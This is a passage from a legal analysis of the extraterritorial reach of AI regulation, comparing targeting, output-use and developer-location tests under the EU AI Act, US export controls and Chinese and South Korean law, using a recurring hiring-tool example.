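The targeting test matters most when a supplier has done nothing to attract the customer. Suppose the Canadian developer offers accounts only in Canada and the United States. A software company in Lyon reads about the model, asks for access, and persuades the developer to open an account and send invoices to France.

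Banking law has a rule for this situation, known as reverse solicitation. From 11 January 2027, a 2024 amendment to the EU's Capital Requirements Directive will generally require a bank from outside the EU to have a branch in a member state to take deposits or lend there. The bank will not need a branch to serve a client who approached it at the client's "own exclusive initiative". This exemption is narrow, because the bank cannot use the client's approach to market other kinds of service, and an approach prompted by someone acting for the bank does not qualify. Investment firms have a similar, older exemption, and in 2021 the EU's securities regulator criticised firms that asked clients to tick a box saying that the transaction was their own idea.

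A developer could argue for the same treatment, because it seems to have done nothing to submit to European rules and the French company knew it was buying abroad. But the AI Act contains no such exemption, although the EU had already written one into its financial laws. The banking exemption also applies client by client, whereas a model is either on the Union market or not. If the exemption covered self-service APIs, it would leave the rule with little effect, because most of their customers sign up without a call from a salesperson.

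A depositor who seeks out a foreign bank accepts the loss of local protection for their own money, whereas the French company in the example would be giving up protection on behalf of other people, such as the job applicants whose CVs its software processes.

Consumer law is less favorable to the supplier when a customer arrives unprompted. In *Emrek* (2013), a man from Saarbrücken in Germany heard from acquaintances about a used-car dealer just across the French border and bought a car there. He had not found the dealer through its website, but the site gave a German mobile number. The Court of Justice held that the consumer did not have to show that the website had led to the contract. If a supplier aims at a country in general, it does not matter how a particular customer found it. The only clear case in which the targeting test protects a supplier and the access test does not is therefore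 an isolated sale by a supplier with no wider interest in the country.

### Room for targeting in the AI Act

The targeting test has some support in the AI Act because the Act grew out of EU product law. Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation, treats products offered for sale online as made available on the market if the offer targets end users in the Union. An offer does so if the business directs its activities to a member state "by any means", a phrase that also appears in the regulation that *Pammer* interpreted. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems, though not to general-purpose models on their own. However, the Blue Guide repeats the targeting rule, and the Commission wants its guidelines on general-purpose models to be read together with the Blue Guide. A developer can therefore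 argue that a model is on the Union market only if its offer targets the Union.

The argument fails because Article 6 makes a targeted offer sufficient but not necessary. An inspector can act against a targeted online listing before anyone has bought the product, which Deli-Vidács describes as a legal presumption that the 2019 regulation introduced. A sale to a customer in Lyon can still meet the ordinary definition of making available, even if the seller did not aim its website there.

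The targeting test has a better basis in another passage of the Blue Guide, under which a supply counts only when the product is *intended* for end use on the Union market. This would protect a developer whose French customer signed up through a VPN with a Canadian address, but not one that sends its invoices to Lyon and so knows where its customer is. The Guide's authority is limited in any case. Noerr's *EU’s new Blue Guide* (2022) objects to passages where the Commission extends the law while claiming to interpret it. A developer that makes the same objection to other parts of the Guide would have a weaker case for relying on it here.

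Other EU statutes also weigh against reading a strict targeting requirement into the AI Act. When EU lawmakers wanted one, they usually referred to offering services to people in the Union or directing activities there, as in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act has no such words. The comparison is not conclusive, because "on the Union market" comes from product law, where authorities already judge online offers case by case. But lawmakers have also left targeting out of product law, as in the rule on online offers of medical devices in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*.

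The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that it does not apply a strict targeting test either. Under the guidelines, a developer whose model reaches the Union inside another company's system avoids the rules only if the developer clearly excluded the Union. Exclusion would be unnecessary if the rules covered only developers who targeted the Union. Whether blocking a country is enough to exclude it is a separate question.

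The most defensible reading is that, until a customer in the EU accepts an offer, targeting decides whether that offer puts the model on the Union market. Once the developer knowingly supplies a customer in the EU, the definition covers the supply even if the developer did not seek out that customer.

### The hiring tool

The Singapore company sold its hiring tool to an employer in France, gave the recruiters logins and knew where they worked, so it is covered under both the targeting test and the access test.

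Whether the Act covers the Canadian developer's model under the targeting test depends on the developer's other business, because its contract with the Singapore company is not aimed at France. *Pammer* allows a court to attribute an intermediary's website to the trader, but only if the intermediary acts on the trader's behalf, and the Singapore company sells its own product for its own profit. If the developer deals only with a few negotiated customers in Asia and North America, its model is outside the Act on this test. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act would still cover the model unless the developer had clearly excluded the EU.

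If the developer also has a public sign-up page that lists France, collects EU VAT numbers and offers hosting in Europe, it has aimed the model at the Union directly. That page puts the model on the Union market, even though the recruiters in Lyon reached it through Singapore.

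## The view that the place where the output is used decides

Suppose the French employer has no login and instead emails its forty CVs to the Singapore company, whose staff run the hiring tool and email back ten names. Nothing that looks like a product has reached France, and the recruiters in Lyon may not know that software chose the names. The effect on the applicants is still much the same as if the recruiters had used the tool themselves.

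Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers and deployers based outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies regardless of where the sale took place or where the server and the company are located.

### Work sent abroad

In recital 22, the legislature explained the rule with the example of a business in the Union that contracts out an activity to an operator outside it (European Commission, *Recital 22*). The operator receives data from the Union, processes it with a system that would count as high-risk, and sends back the output. By the legislature's own account, that system is not placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union.

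The recital's two aims are to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the Union. Without point (c), an employer that found the rules on recruitment tools burdensome could send applicants' CVs to a country without such rules, and the operator there would have no obligations under the Act. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, likewise sees subcontracting by European businesses as the main target of point (c). Okoro and Radeljić give examples from African outsourcing, such as a risk score that a firm in Lagos produces for an EU lender.

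The Act makes two exemptions for outputs. It does not cover a system outside the Union market if people in the Union use its output solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not cover foreign police forces that share results with European police under a cooperation agreement, if their country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

The article is much wider than the recital's example because it does not require a contract with anyone in the Union. Okoro and Radeljić point out that the Act has no detailed test of when someone "uses" an output in the Union. They list cases that official guidance barely addresses, such as incidental access and dashboards shared across a corporate group. If a bank's Nairobi office scores Kenyan borrowers and a manager in Paris looks briefly at the totals each quarter, it is unclear whether the scores are used in France.

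### How the intent condition left the article

Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign companies only so far as the output is "intended to be used in the Union". The article has no such condition. The difference goes back to the negotiations.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had "is used" in both the article and the matching recital, and the Council kept those words in the article in its position of December 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament changed both passages to "intended to be used". A November 2023 note from the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, sets the three versions of the article beside a draft agreement, which reads "is used" again. The negotiators had marked this wording as ready to confirm and recorded the Parliament's text as its origin, although the article no longer contained the Parliament's condition, which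 remained in the recital.

Perhaps the negotiators thought intention too hard to prove, or perhaps they saw little difference between the two phrases. Either way, recital 22 is a weaker guide than recital 97. Recital 97 only helps to explain an undefined word, while reading recital 22 into the article would add a condition that the legislature removed, which is hard to reconcile with *Nilsson*. Recital 22 can still help a court decide what "used" means. An output that reaches Lyon in a forwarded email is present in the Union, but arguably nobody there uses it.

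### Bartylla's test

Benedikt Bartylla, a legal researcher in Marburg, gives the most developed reading of the article in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*. He separates two situations that the article's wording does not distinguish.

Bartylla uses the term AI-outsourcing for cases like the one in the recital, where someone in the Union receives output from an operator abroad. He would ask whether the operator would have placed the system on the EU market if it had supplied that recipient with the system instead of the output. If so, he would treat the output as used in the EU. A French employer that contracts out its screening to an operator abroad then gets the same legal result as one that buys the tool.

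In AI-offshoring, the business that wants the output runs the system itself, outside the EU. The obvious approach is to ask whether the activity puts anyone in the EU at risk. Bartylla rejects this for most cases, since it would make point (c) a general effects rule, much like the one in South Korea's AI law. His own test has three steps:

- **Physical environments.** If a system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. Software that regulates the temperature of a server farm in Canada is used in Canada, even if EU customers depend on the servers.
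- **Other EU laws.** If another EU law already regulates the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that law applies to the activity. Examples are data protection, banking and employment discrimination law.
- **Affected people.** In the few remaining cases, such as AI in arbitration or systems under the Act's transparency rules, the output is used where the affected person is.

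The argument depends mostly on the step that borrows from other EU laws, which Bartylla defends partly on policy grounds. Those laws contain compromises about cross-border business, such as the exemption for bank clients who approach a foreign bank themselves, and he sees no sign that the AI Act was meant to disturb them. Borrowing their scope also makes the rule more predictable for companies that already know whether those laws cover them.

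Bartylla's argument from the Act's text is less convincing. Article 2(1)(g) extends the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". The Parliament had limited this to people harmed by systems on the Union market or in service there. Bartylla treats that limit as still implied in the final text, and concludes that the legislature did not want an affected person's location to trigger the Act. But the November 2023 draft had already widened the limit to systems "used within the Union", and the final version dropped it. It is at least as natural to infer that the limit no longer applies.

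Bartylla thinks the missing intent condition makes little practical difference. A provider generally does not care where its customers use the output, so the relevant intention must be that of the deployer or other user. Several of the borrowed laws already require something like this intention, and for the others he would apply recital 22. He thinks it should be enough that users know they are using the output in the EU, and nearly all users would know.

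Bartylla adds a limit for providers, based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires restrictions on rights to be proportionate. The person who uses the output triggers the rule, but the provider bears most of the consequences. He considers this disproportionate if the provider has done everything reasonable to keep its system's outputs from being used in the EU, for example by building in warnings. The Charter is a firmer legal basis for a limit than recital 22 because it ranks above the Act, while a recital does not.

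### The foreign headquarters and the dating app

In one of Bartylla's two examples of offshoring, a company based outside the EU uses an AI system at its headquarters to evaluate applications for a job in the EU. Suppose the headquarters is in Toronto, the job is in the company's Lyon office, and the Toronto staff run the system, read the scores and choose the candidate.

The system controls no physical environment, so the next question under Bartylla's test is whether another EU law covers the activity. EU discrimination law regulates hiring, and the French rules that implement it should protect people who apply for a job in France. Under this test, the output is therefore used in the Union, even though nobody in France sees a score.

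The answer is less clear if the company has no European office and is hiring one engineer to work from home in Lyon. Discrimination law probably still applies. Data protection law may not, because assessing a job applicant is not offering that person goods or services. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines take this view of a Monaco company that runs payroll for its staff living in France and Italy. The two EU laws would then differ on whether the hiring is covered. Discrimination law should probably prevail, since biased selection is a main reason why the AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk. But that result depends heavily on the judgement that two laws address "essentially similar" risks.

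The other example is a dating app from outside the EU that has users there. Its matching algorithm relies on biometric categorisation that the Act prohibits, such as inferring sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Matching people processes their personal data, so Bartylla's test uses the GDPR's targeting rule. Under that rule, the Act covers an app that advertises in Paris, and the ban applies.

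If the app serves only Canada and a user from Montreal keeps her account after moving to Lyon, neither the GDPR's rule on offering services nor the AI Act applies to the app, though the algorithm still classifies her face in the same way. A test based on risk to people in the EU would cover her. Excluding her is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting people in the Union, particularly when the Act bans the practice. But covering her would require a company in Montreal to follow EU law because one customer moved.

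### The Commission's July 2026 guidelines

The European Commission has addressed these questions only for Article 50, which sets transparency duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must label some published texts and all deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, shortly before Article 50 began to apply.

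The Commission starts from the article's rule that the Act applies to providers outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the Union. It makes an exception for providers of interactive or generative systems that are neither on the EU market nor in service there. "Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" of such a system should not by itself make the duties apply. A provider that sells the same system in the EU cannot rely on this exception.

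Even where the exception applies, national market surveillance authorities can still treat the outputs as non-compliant. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the exception as subject to the authority's assessment. The Commission's wording is narrower because it concerns the outputs, not the provider's status. A French authority might therefore object to an unmarked video in France even though its foreign provider had no duty to mark it, but the Commission's passage gives no legal basis for doing so.

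The duties apply to a deployer outside the EU if the deployer itself foresees that the output will be disseminated and used in the Union. It foresees this if it directs or authorises distribution there. The Commission's examples include a deployer posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet and a foreign company making a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU. Deployers are exempt if the content reaches EU audiences through channels that are "unforeseeable and outside their control". Because both conditions must hold, a deployer that can foresee people re-uploading its video in France is not exempt merely because it cannot stop them.

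Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the internet example is broad because it covers content that does not target the EU. A shop in Nairobi that posts a deepfake advertisement for Kenyan customers on an open website would have to label it under EU law. In *Pammer*, by contrast, it was not enough that a website was accessible.

The European Commission's May consultation text, *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), contained neither exception and stated the output rule without limits for both providers and deployers. The closest it came to a limit was an example saying that a generative system marketed only outside the EU "may" be covered if its outputs were "intended to be used in the Union". The final version drops that example. It also cites recital 22 beside Article 2(1)(c), where the draft had cited only point (a), apparently by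 mistake. The Commission thus partly addresses the recital's concern, but it relies on foresight and authorisation instead of intention.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and they may not all apply the exceptions in the same way. The Commission's questions-and-answers page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, still states the rule for foreign providers without the exceptions. The guidelines also do not apply to high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. A provider of such a system can argue that "used in the Union" must mean the same thing throughout the Act, since one provision sets the scope for all of it. This is a good argument, but the Commission has not committed to it.

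### Why the rule does not reach a model on its own

Because point (c) mentions only AI systems, a French company's use of text a model helped to write does not bring the model's developer under the Act. The July guidelines make the same distinction for transparency, and only encourage model developers to build in marking that would help downstream companies.

Once the model is part of a system, the output rule applies to whoever provides or deploys that system. In the hiring tool, the model may produce the words and scores, but the ranking is the tool's output.

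This leaves a gap when the work is done abroad. The Commission's view is that a model can reach the Union market inside someone else's system, but this requires the system itself to reach the Union. If the Singapore company keeps the tool in Singapore and emails the results, the system does not reach the Union. The Act then covers the tool but may not cover the model inside it, in which case the company would have to obtain the developer's documentation by contract.

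A developer can also sell something that is already a system. The July guidelines treat a company as the provider of a system if customers can build its generative application into their own processes "without the need for modifications or additional components". An API that offers an assistant with its own instructions, web search and content filters might fit that description, and the output rule would then apply to the developer directly. Many developers offer both bare models and such assistants through the same API, so whether the rule applies to them directly can differ from one request to the next.

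### Being bound by other people's acts

Hickman and Harper, in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, argue that the article can bind companies because of acts they do not control. In their example, a British design firm uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. Read literally, the article covers the British firm as a deployer, even if it did not know about the French office. A contract banning use in the EU would not help, because the customer could break it.

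A company can be within the Act's scope and have almost no duties under it, so the example is less alarming than it looks. A logo is not normally a deepfake, so the firm would have nothing to label and would have few duties beyond the Act's general requirement on AI literacy.

The objection is much stronger for the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose a Texan company sells CV-screening software only in North America, and the Toronto headquarters uses it to fill the job in Lyon. Read literally, the article covers the Texan company too. Its duties would include managing risks, checking training data and preparing technical documentation, all of which it needs to do while building the product. Hermanns and colleagues make the general point that a developer has to anticipate where people will use the results before anyone has used them. Ho-Dac doubts that the rule is foreseeable or practicable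 for providers unless companies worldwide adopt the EU's standards anyway.

Defenders of the broad wording reply that any narrower rule would be easy to avoid. If the provider's declared intention determined whether the Act applied, one sentence in its terms of use would take it outside the Act. If only a direct contract with an EU customer counted, a European group could have a subsidiary in Singapore order the rankings and forward them to Lyon. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid AI rules, describes another technique, in which a company places a human decision-maker between the system and the EU, then argues that people there are using a human decision and not an AI output.

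Okoro and Radeljić answer that last argument well by arguing that an output can still be in use where it informs or supports a decision. A recruiter who chooses three people from a list of ten has used the list. It would be different if the recruiter had never seen the ranking.

The risk of avoidance justifies a rule that goes beyond market placement and does not depend on what a provider declares, but not one that binds the Texan company if it had no way of knowing about the job in Lyon. A foreseeability condition would protect that company and still cover most deliberate avoidance, since a firm that screens CVs for a French client can foresee that the client will use the results in France.

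The weak point in the Commission's version is that it lists "unauthorised" as an alternative to "unforeseeable". A provider could ban EU use in its terms, know that customers ignore the ban, and still claim the exception. Under Bartylla's limit, the provider would have to show that it had taken all reasonable steps, which is harder to fake. His version is better, though it gives authorities more to investigate.

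### The hiring tool

If the recruiters in Lyon log in to the hiring tool, the output test leads to the same result as the access and targeting tests. The recruiters use the ranking in France, so the Singapore company is covered.

If the Singapore company runs the tool itself and emails the ten names, the output test is the only one of the three that clearly covers it. The use in France is the purpose of the contract, so no exception for incidental or unforeseeable use could apply. The French employer might fall outside the Act. Under the July guidelines, a company that merely commissions an advertisement is not a deployer of the agency's AI. By analogy, an employer that asks for a shortlist and leaves the method to the contractor does not deploy the tool. The duties would then fall on the Singapore company alone.

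Under both versions of this test, the Canadian developer is outside the Act as long as it supplies only a model. If it supplies an assistant that already counts as a system, the literal wording covers it, and it would need something like the Commission's exception to fall outside the Act. The requests come from Singapore, and the only clue to where the answers go is a few CVs in French. Whether the use is unforeseeable depends on whether the developer must foresee that this customer serves French employers, or only that some of its customers are bound to serve Europeans, and the Commission has not said which.

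## The view that the developer's or server's location decides

Under the location test, one country governs a hosted model, either the one where the developer works or the one where the servers storing the parameters are. Other countries rely on that country to govern it properly. If an employer in Lyon used a model developed and hosted outside the EU to screen job applicants, France's interest in who gets the job would give French or EU authorities a say over the employer but not over the model.

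The case for this view is strongest when it gives jurisdiction to the developer's home state. The same hosted model serves every customer, and much of what regulators want from a developer happens once, during training and testing. If thirty countries each prescribe their own safety tests and documents, the developer has to satisfy all thirty. Some duties may conflict. One country might require the developer to keep records of requests so that police can trace misuse, while another requires it to delete them to protect users. With a single home regulator, the developer can read the rules before it starts training.

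The home state can also enforce its rules. Canadian authorities can search the developer's offices, question its engineers and have a court order the model switched off, while a French authority can only write to the developer. Foreign rules that nobody can enforce mostly burden developers who would have behaved well anyway.

The weakness of this view is that people harmed abroad have no vote in the developer's home state. The EU has had a similar problem among its member states since 2000.

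### The country-of-origin rule

The E-Commerce Directive gives a provider's home state control over its online services within the EU. Article 3 requires each member state to make providers established on its territory comply with its national law within a broad "coordinated field", and forbids other member states to restrict those providers' services for reasons within that field. An annex exempts some subjects, including consumer contracts and copyright, which stays territorial. An API fits the directive's definition of an online service because the developer normally charges for it and supplies it electronically, at a distance and on request.

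A provider's home state is where it is established, meaning where it pursues a real economic activity from a fixed base for an indefinite period. Under Article 2, having the necessary technology in a country does not in itself create an establishment there. Under Recital 19, a website operator's place of establishment does not depend on where its equipment is or where people can open the site. A company with several establishments is treated as established where its activities for the service in question are centred. The drafters wanted services supervised at the source, and the people who decide how a service works are at the company's offices. If server location determined jurisdiction, a provider could quickly change its regulator by renting space in another data centre.

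The Court of Justice read the rule strictly in *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023). A 2021 Austrian law required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up complaint procedures for illegal content and publish regular reports. Google, Meta and TikTok offered their platforms through Irish companies and argued that only Ireland could impose such duties. Austria relied on Article 3(4), an exception that lets a member state act against "a given" online service for reasons such as protecting consumers or public security. The state must normally notify the Commission and ask the home state to act first.

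The court held that this exception does not cover a general law for a whole category of services. A country cannot ask the home state to act against providers it has not identified, and if such laws were allowed, a provider would have to follow the laws of its home state and of every other state it serves. Austria could still act against one platform over a particular problem.

A model developer established in Paris could use this judgment to challenge a general German law on chatbots, but not the AI Act, because the country-of-origin rule limits only national laws and the Act applies in both France and Germany.

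The Canadian developer cannot use the rule. Article 3 protects services "from another Member State", and recital 58 excludes providers established in third countries. One reason for the exclusion is that Austria has to trust Ireland because EU law obliges Ireland to supervise its companies, and the Commission can sue Ireland if it does not. Canada has no such obligation to Austria. The developer could gain the protection by running its European service from a real Irish business, as Google and Meta do, but it would still have to comply with the AI Act.

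### Emails in Dublin

American law has also moved away from the place of the servers, though in a way that gives less support to the idea of a single home regulator. In 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for emails in a Microsoft account that prosecutors had linked to drug trafficking. The emails were in a data centre in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over although its American staff could retrieve them. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft, holding that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not apply abroad and that the intrusion on the customer's privacy would happen in Dublin.

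The result depended on a fairly arbitrary fact, the country the user had entered at sign-up. Microsoft stored the account in Ireland on that basis, without checking it. Google's network raised a harder problem, because it moved data between countries automatically and could split a single message across several. In 2017 a judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce data stored this way.

In March 2018, after the Supreme Court had heard Microsoft's case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Court then declared the case moot. The provider can ask a court to set an order aside if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under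 the Act.

The CLOUD Act concerns evidence for criminal cases and gives no one power over a model's safety. But for parameters on a rented server, as for the emails in Dublin, which company controls the data matters more than where the disk is. This favours the developer's seat over the server's location as a basis for jurisdiction. Other jurisdictions can still apply, as EU data-protection law does to those emails.

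### When remote use is an export

Export control is the most direct way for a state to govern technology that its companies supply abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sending the software abroad is an export. On this view, a developer that serves a model from Virginia to a user in Lyon through an API can place it on the EU market, as the European Commission reads the AI Act, without exporting it from the United States.

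A developer that sends a model's parameters, or weights, abroad transfers the technology itself. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control excluded open-weight models and models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but covered weights that a foreign company trained on chips made with American technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that a new rule formally rescinded most of the framework on 19 November 2026 and deleted the classification for model weights.

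No entry on the US control list is specific to model weights, but weights may still fall under the general definition of "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, other listed countries or Macau. The rule applies wherever the data centre and the customer's office are, because it depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid it by renting the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the licence is for the chips, so the rule does not make ordinary API access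 to a model an export.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control remote access to American goods, software or technology whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

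### Two models withdrawn in an afternoon

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if it already had that power. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without public rulemaking. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Fable had been released to the public that week, while Mythos, the more capable model, was available only to selected users.

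Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attributed the controls to a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

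The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. The department also had to treat API access as a "release" of the model, contradicting the bureau's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014.

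A regulator could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can "distil" a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy from the export regulations. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy fits the text of the regulations well but is weaker on the facts, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reconstructing source code is to copy a program.

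Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which particular answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something like a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and the controls ended a week later.

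The episode strongly supports the location test on enforcement. One letter to one company stopped a service worldwide within hours, which no foreign regulator could have done. In June the US government had the means to enforce its rule, which the EU lacks against the Canadian developer, but the validity of the US rule was in question.

The episode is poor evidence for the other advantages of home-state control. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. Customers abroad lost the service without a hearing. Clear rules did not follow either. An executive order of 2 June had offered developers a voluntary government review before release, and on 26 June another developer limited a launch to trusted partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump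 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". It also notes that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in August without publishing it, so a French authority that deferred to the home state would be relying on rules it could not read.

The US government can also control only the models within its reach, and a customer who loses access to an American model can often switch to another. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models account for an estimated 61% or so of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and restrictions may speed up the shift to them.

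### Choosing a lenient home

If only the home state's law counts, a developer can base itself in a state with weak rules. That state gets the jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm falls on people elsewhere. Model parameters are easy to copy to another country, and a small developer can move nearly as easily.

Europe's data-protection law provides a test of the worry, because the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. For many large American platforms, that is the Irish authority, which proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board made the Irish authority reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

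Defenders of the location test reply that a company is harder to move than a file. Establishment depends on real activity, so a letterbox address is not enough, and a developer of the largest models needs researchers, capital and many chips. Recital 57 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive also allows a member state to act against a provider that settles in another member state to avoid the first state's law but directs all or most of its activity to that first state.

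The reply works fairly well within the EU, where the WhatsApp fine went up because a common body could overrule the lenient authority. Canada and France share no such body and no minimum standard of protection. The evasion doctrine would not help much either, because a developer that sells everywhere does not direct most of its activity to any one country. The EU has also retreated from home-state control where the stakes are highest, and the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and general-purpose models under the AI Act.

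### The hiring tool

If jurisdiction depends on where the developer is based, Canada governs the model, Singapore governs the hiring tool and the EU governs only the French employer. A rejected applicant in Lyon who blamed the model would depend on Canadian law, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025.

If server location decides jurisdiction, the United States governs the model only until the cloud company moves the work elsewhere. Server location is therefore a bad reason to exclude French or EU law, but it still matters in practice. The US export regulations cover items on American soil whatever their origin, so the Commerce Department could try to send a letter like its June one to the Canadian developer or its American cloud host. The recruiters in Lyon would then lose their ranking because of an order from Washington. The developer could reduce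 that risk by moving the parameters to its own servers in Canada, although the move would itself be an export.

Canada and the United States thus both have good claims to regulate the model, and they can enforce those claims more easily than any European regulator could enforce its own, but neither claim stops the AI Act from applying.

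## How laws outside the EU draw the line

Suppose the Singapore company sells its hiring tool, still built on the Canadian developer's model, to an employer in Shanghai, Seoul, Manchester or Denver instead of Lyon. None of the AI laws in those places copies Article 2 of the EU's AI Act. Even South Korea, which based much of its law on the Act, wrote a different rule on scope.

### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. In the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 2 applies the measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

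Article 2 applies the access test to only one audience. It applies wherever the developer and its servers are located, and whether or not the supplier aimed its service at China. Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator notifies other authorities to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice can mean blocking it.

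According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final measures are narrower and require one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities".

Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to provide generative AI services, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces". This could be read to cover a developer that opens its API to the Chinese public, or a company that builds a public chatbot by calling someone else's API. Both companies could be providers of the same service. The duty in Article 7 to use foundation models from lawful sources makes more sense if some providers build on models they did not train.

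The employer in Shanghai falls within the exclusion as long as it only uses the tool itself. Whether the measures cover the Singapore company depends on whether employers count as "the public". Article 22 defines users as organisations and individuals, which suggests that business customers can count. A tool on sale to any employer in China is therefore more likely to be covered than one built for a single client. The tool must also generate content, so the measures would probably apply to a written explanation of each score but might not apply to a bare ranking. The Canadian developer has sold nothing in China and is outside the measures unless its own API is open to the public there.

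### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 4(1) applies it to conduct within the country and to some conduct abroad. In a 2025 analysis, Sun Gyoo Kang describes the foreign conduct covered as activities that "affect the domestic market or users".

Of the four tests, this is closest to the output test, but it is wider because it does not require any output to reach Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests that an indirect effect on the Korean market may be enough, even if nobody has placed the system on that market. However, Article 4(1) does not contain the word "indirectly". Korean competition law also applies to foreign conduct that affects the domestic market, but in 2014 the Korean Supreme Court limited it to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably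 foreseeable. If courts read the AI Basic Act as narrowly, it would probably not cover the Canadian developer when the only link to Korea is a customer in Singapore whose own customers the developer does not know.

The Korean rule is narrower than the EU's in one respect. In Kang's translation, a "user" is a person who receives AI products or services, and an "affected person" is someone whose life, safety or fundamental rights those products or services significantly affect. Article 4(1) mentions users but not affected persons. If a company in Toronto uses AI to screen job applicants who live in Busan, the users are its recruiters in Toronto. The applicants are affected persons, so the Act would apply only if screening them affects the Korean market.

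If the employer is in Seoul, the Singapore company is clearly covered because its customer is a user in Korea. Its tool is also "high-impact AI", a category that includes employment assessments under Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). The company would need a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, human oversight and records kept for five years.

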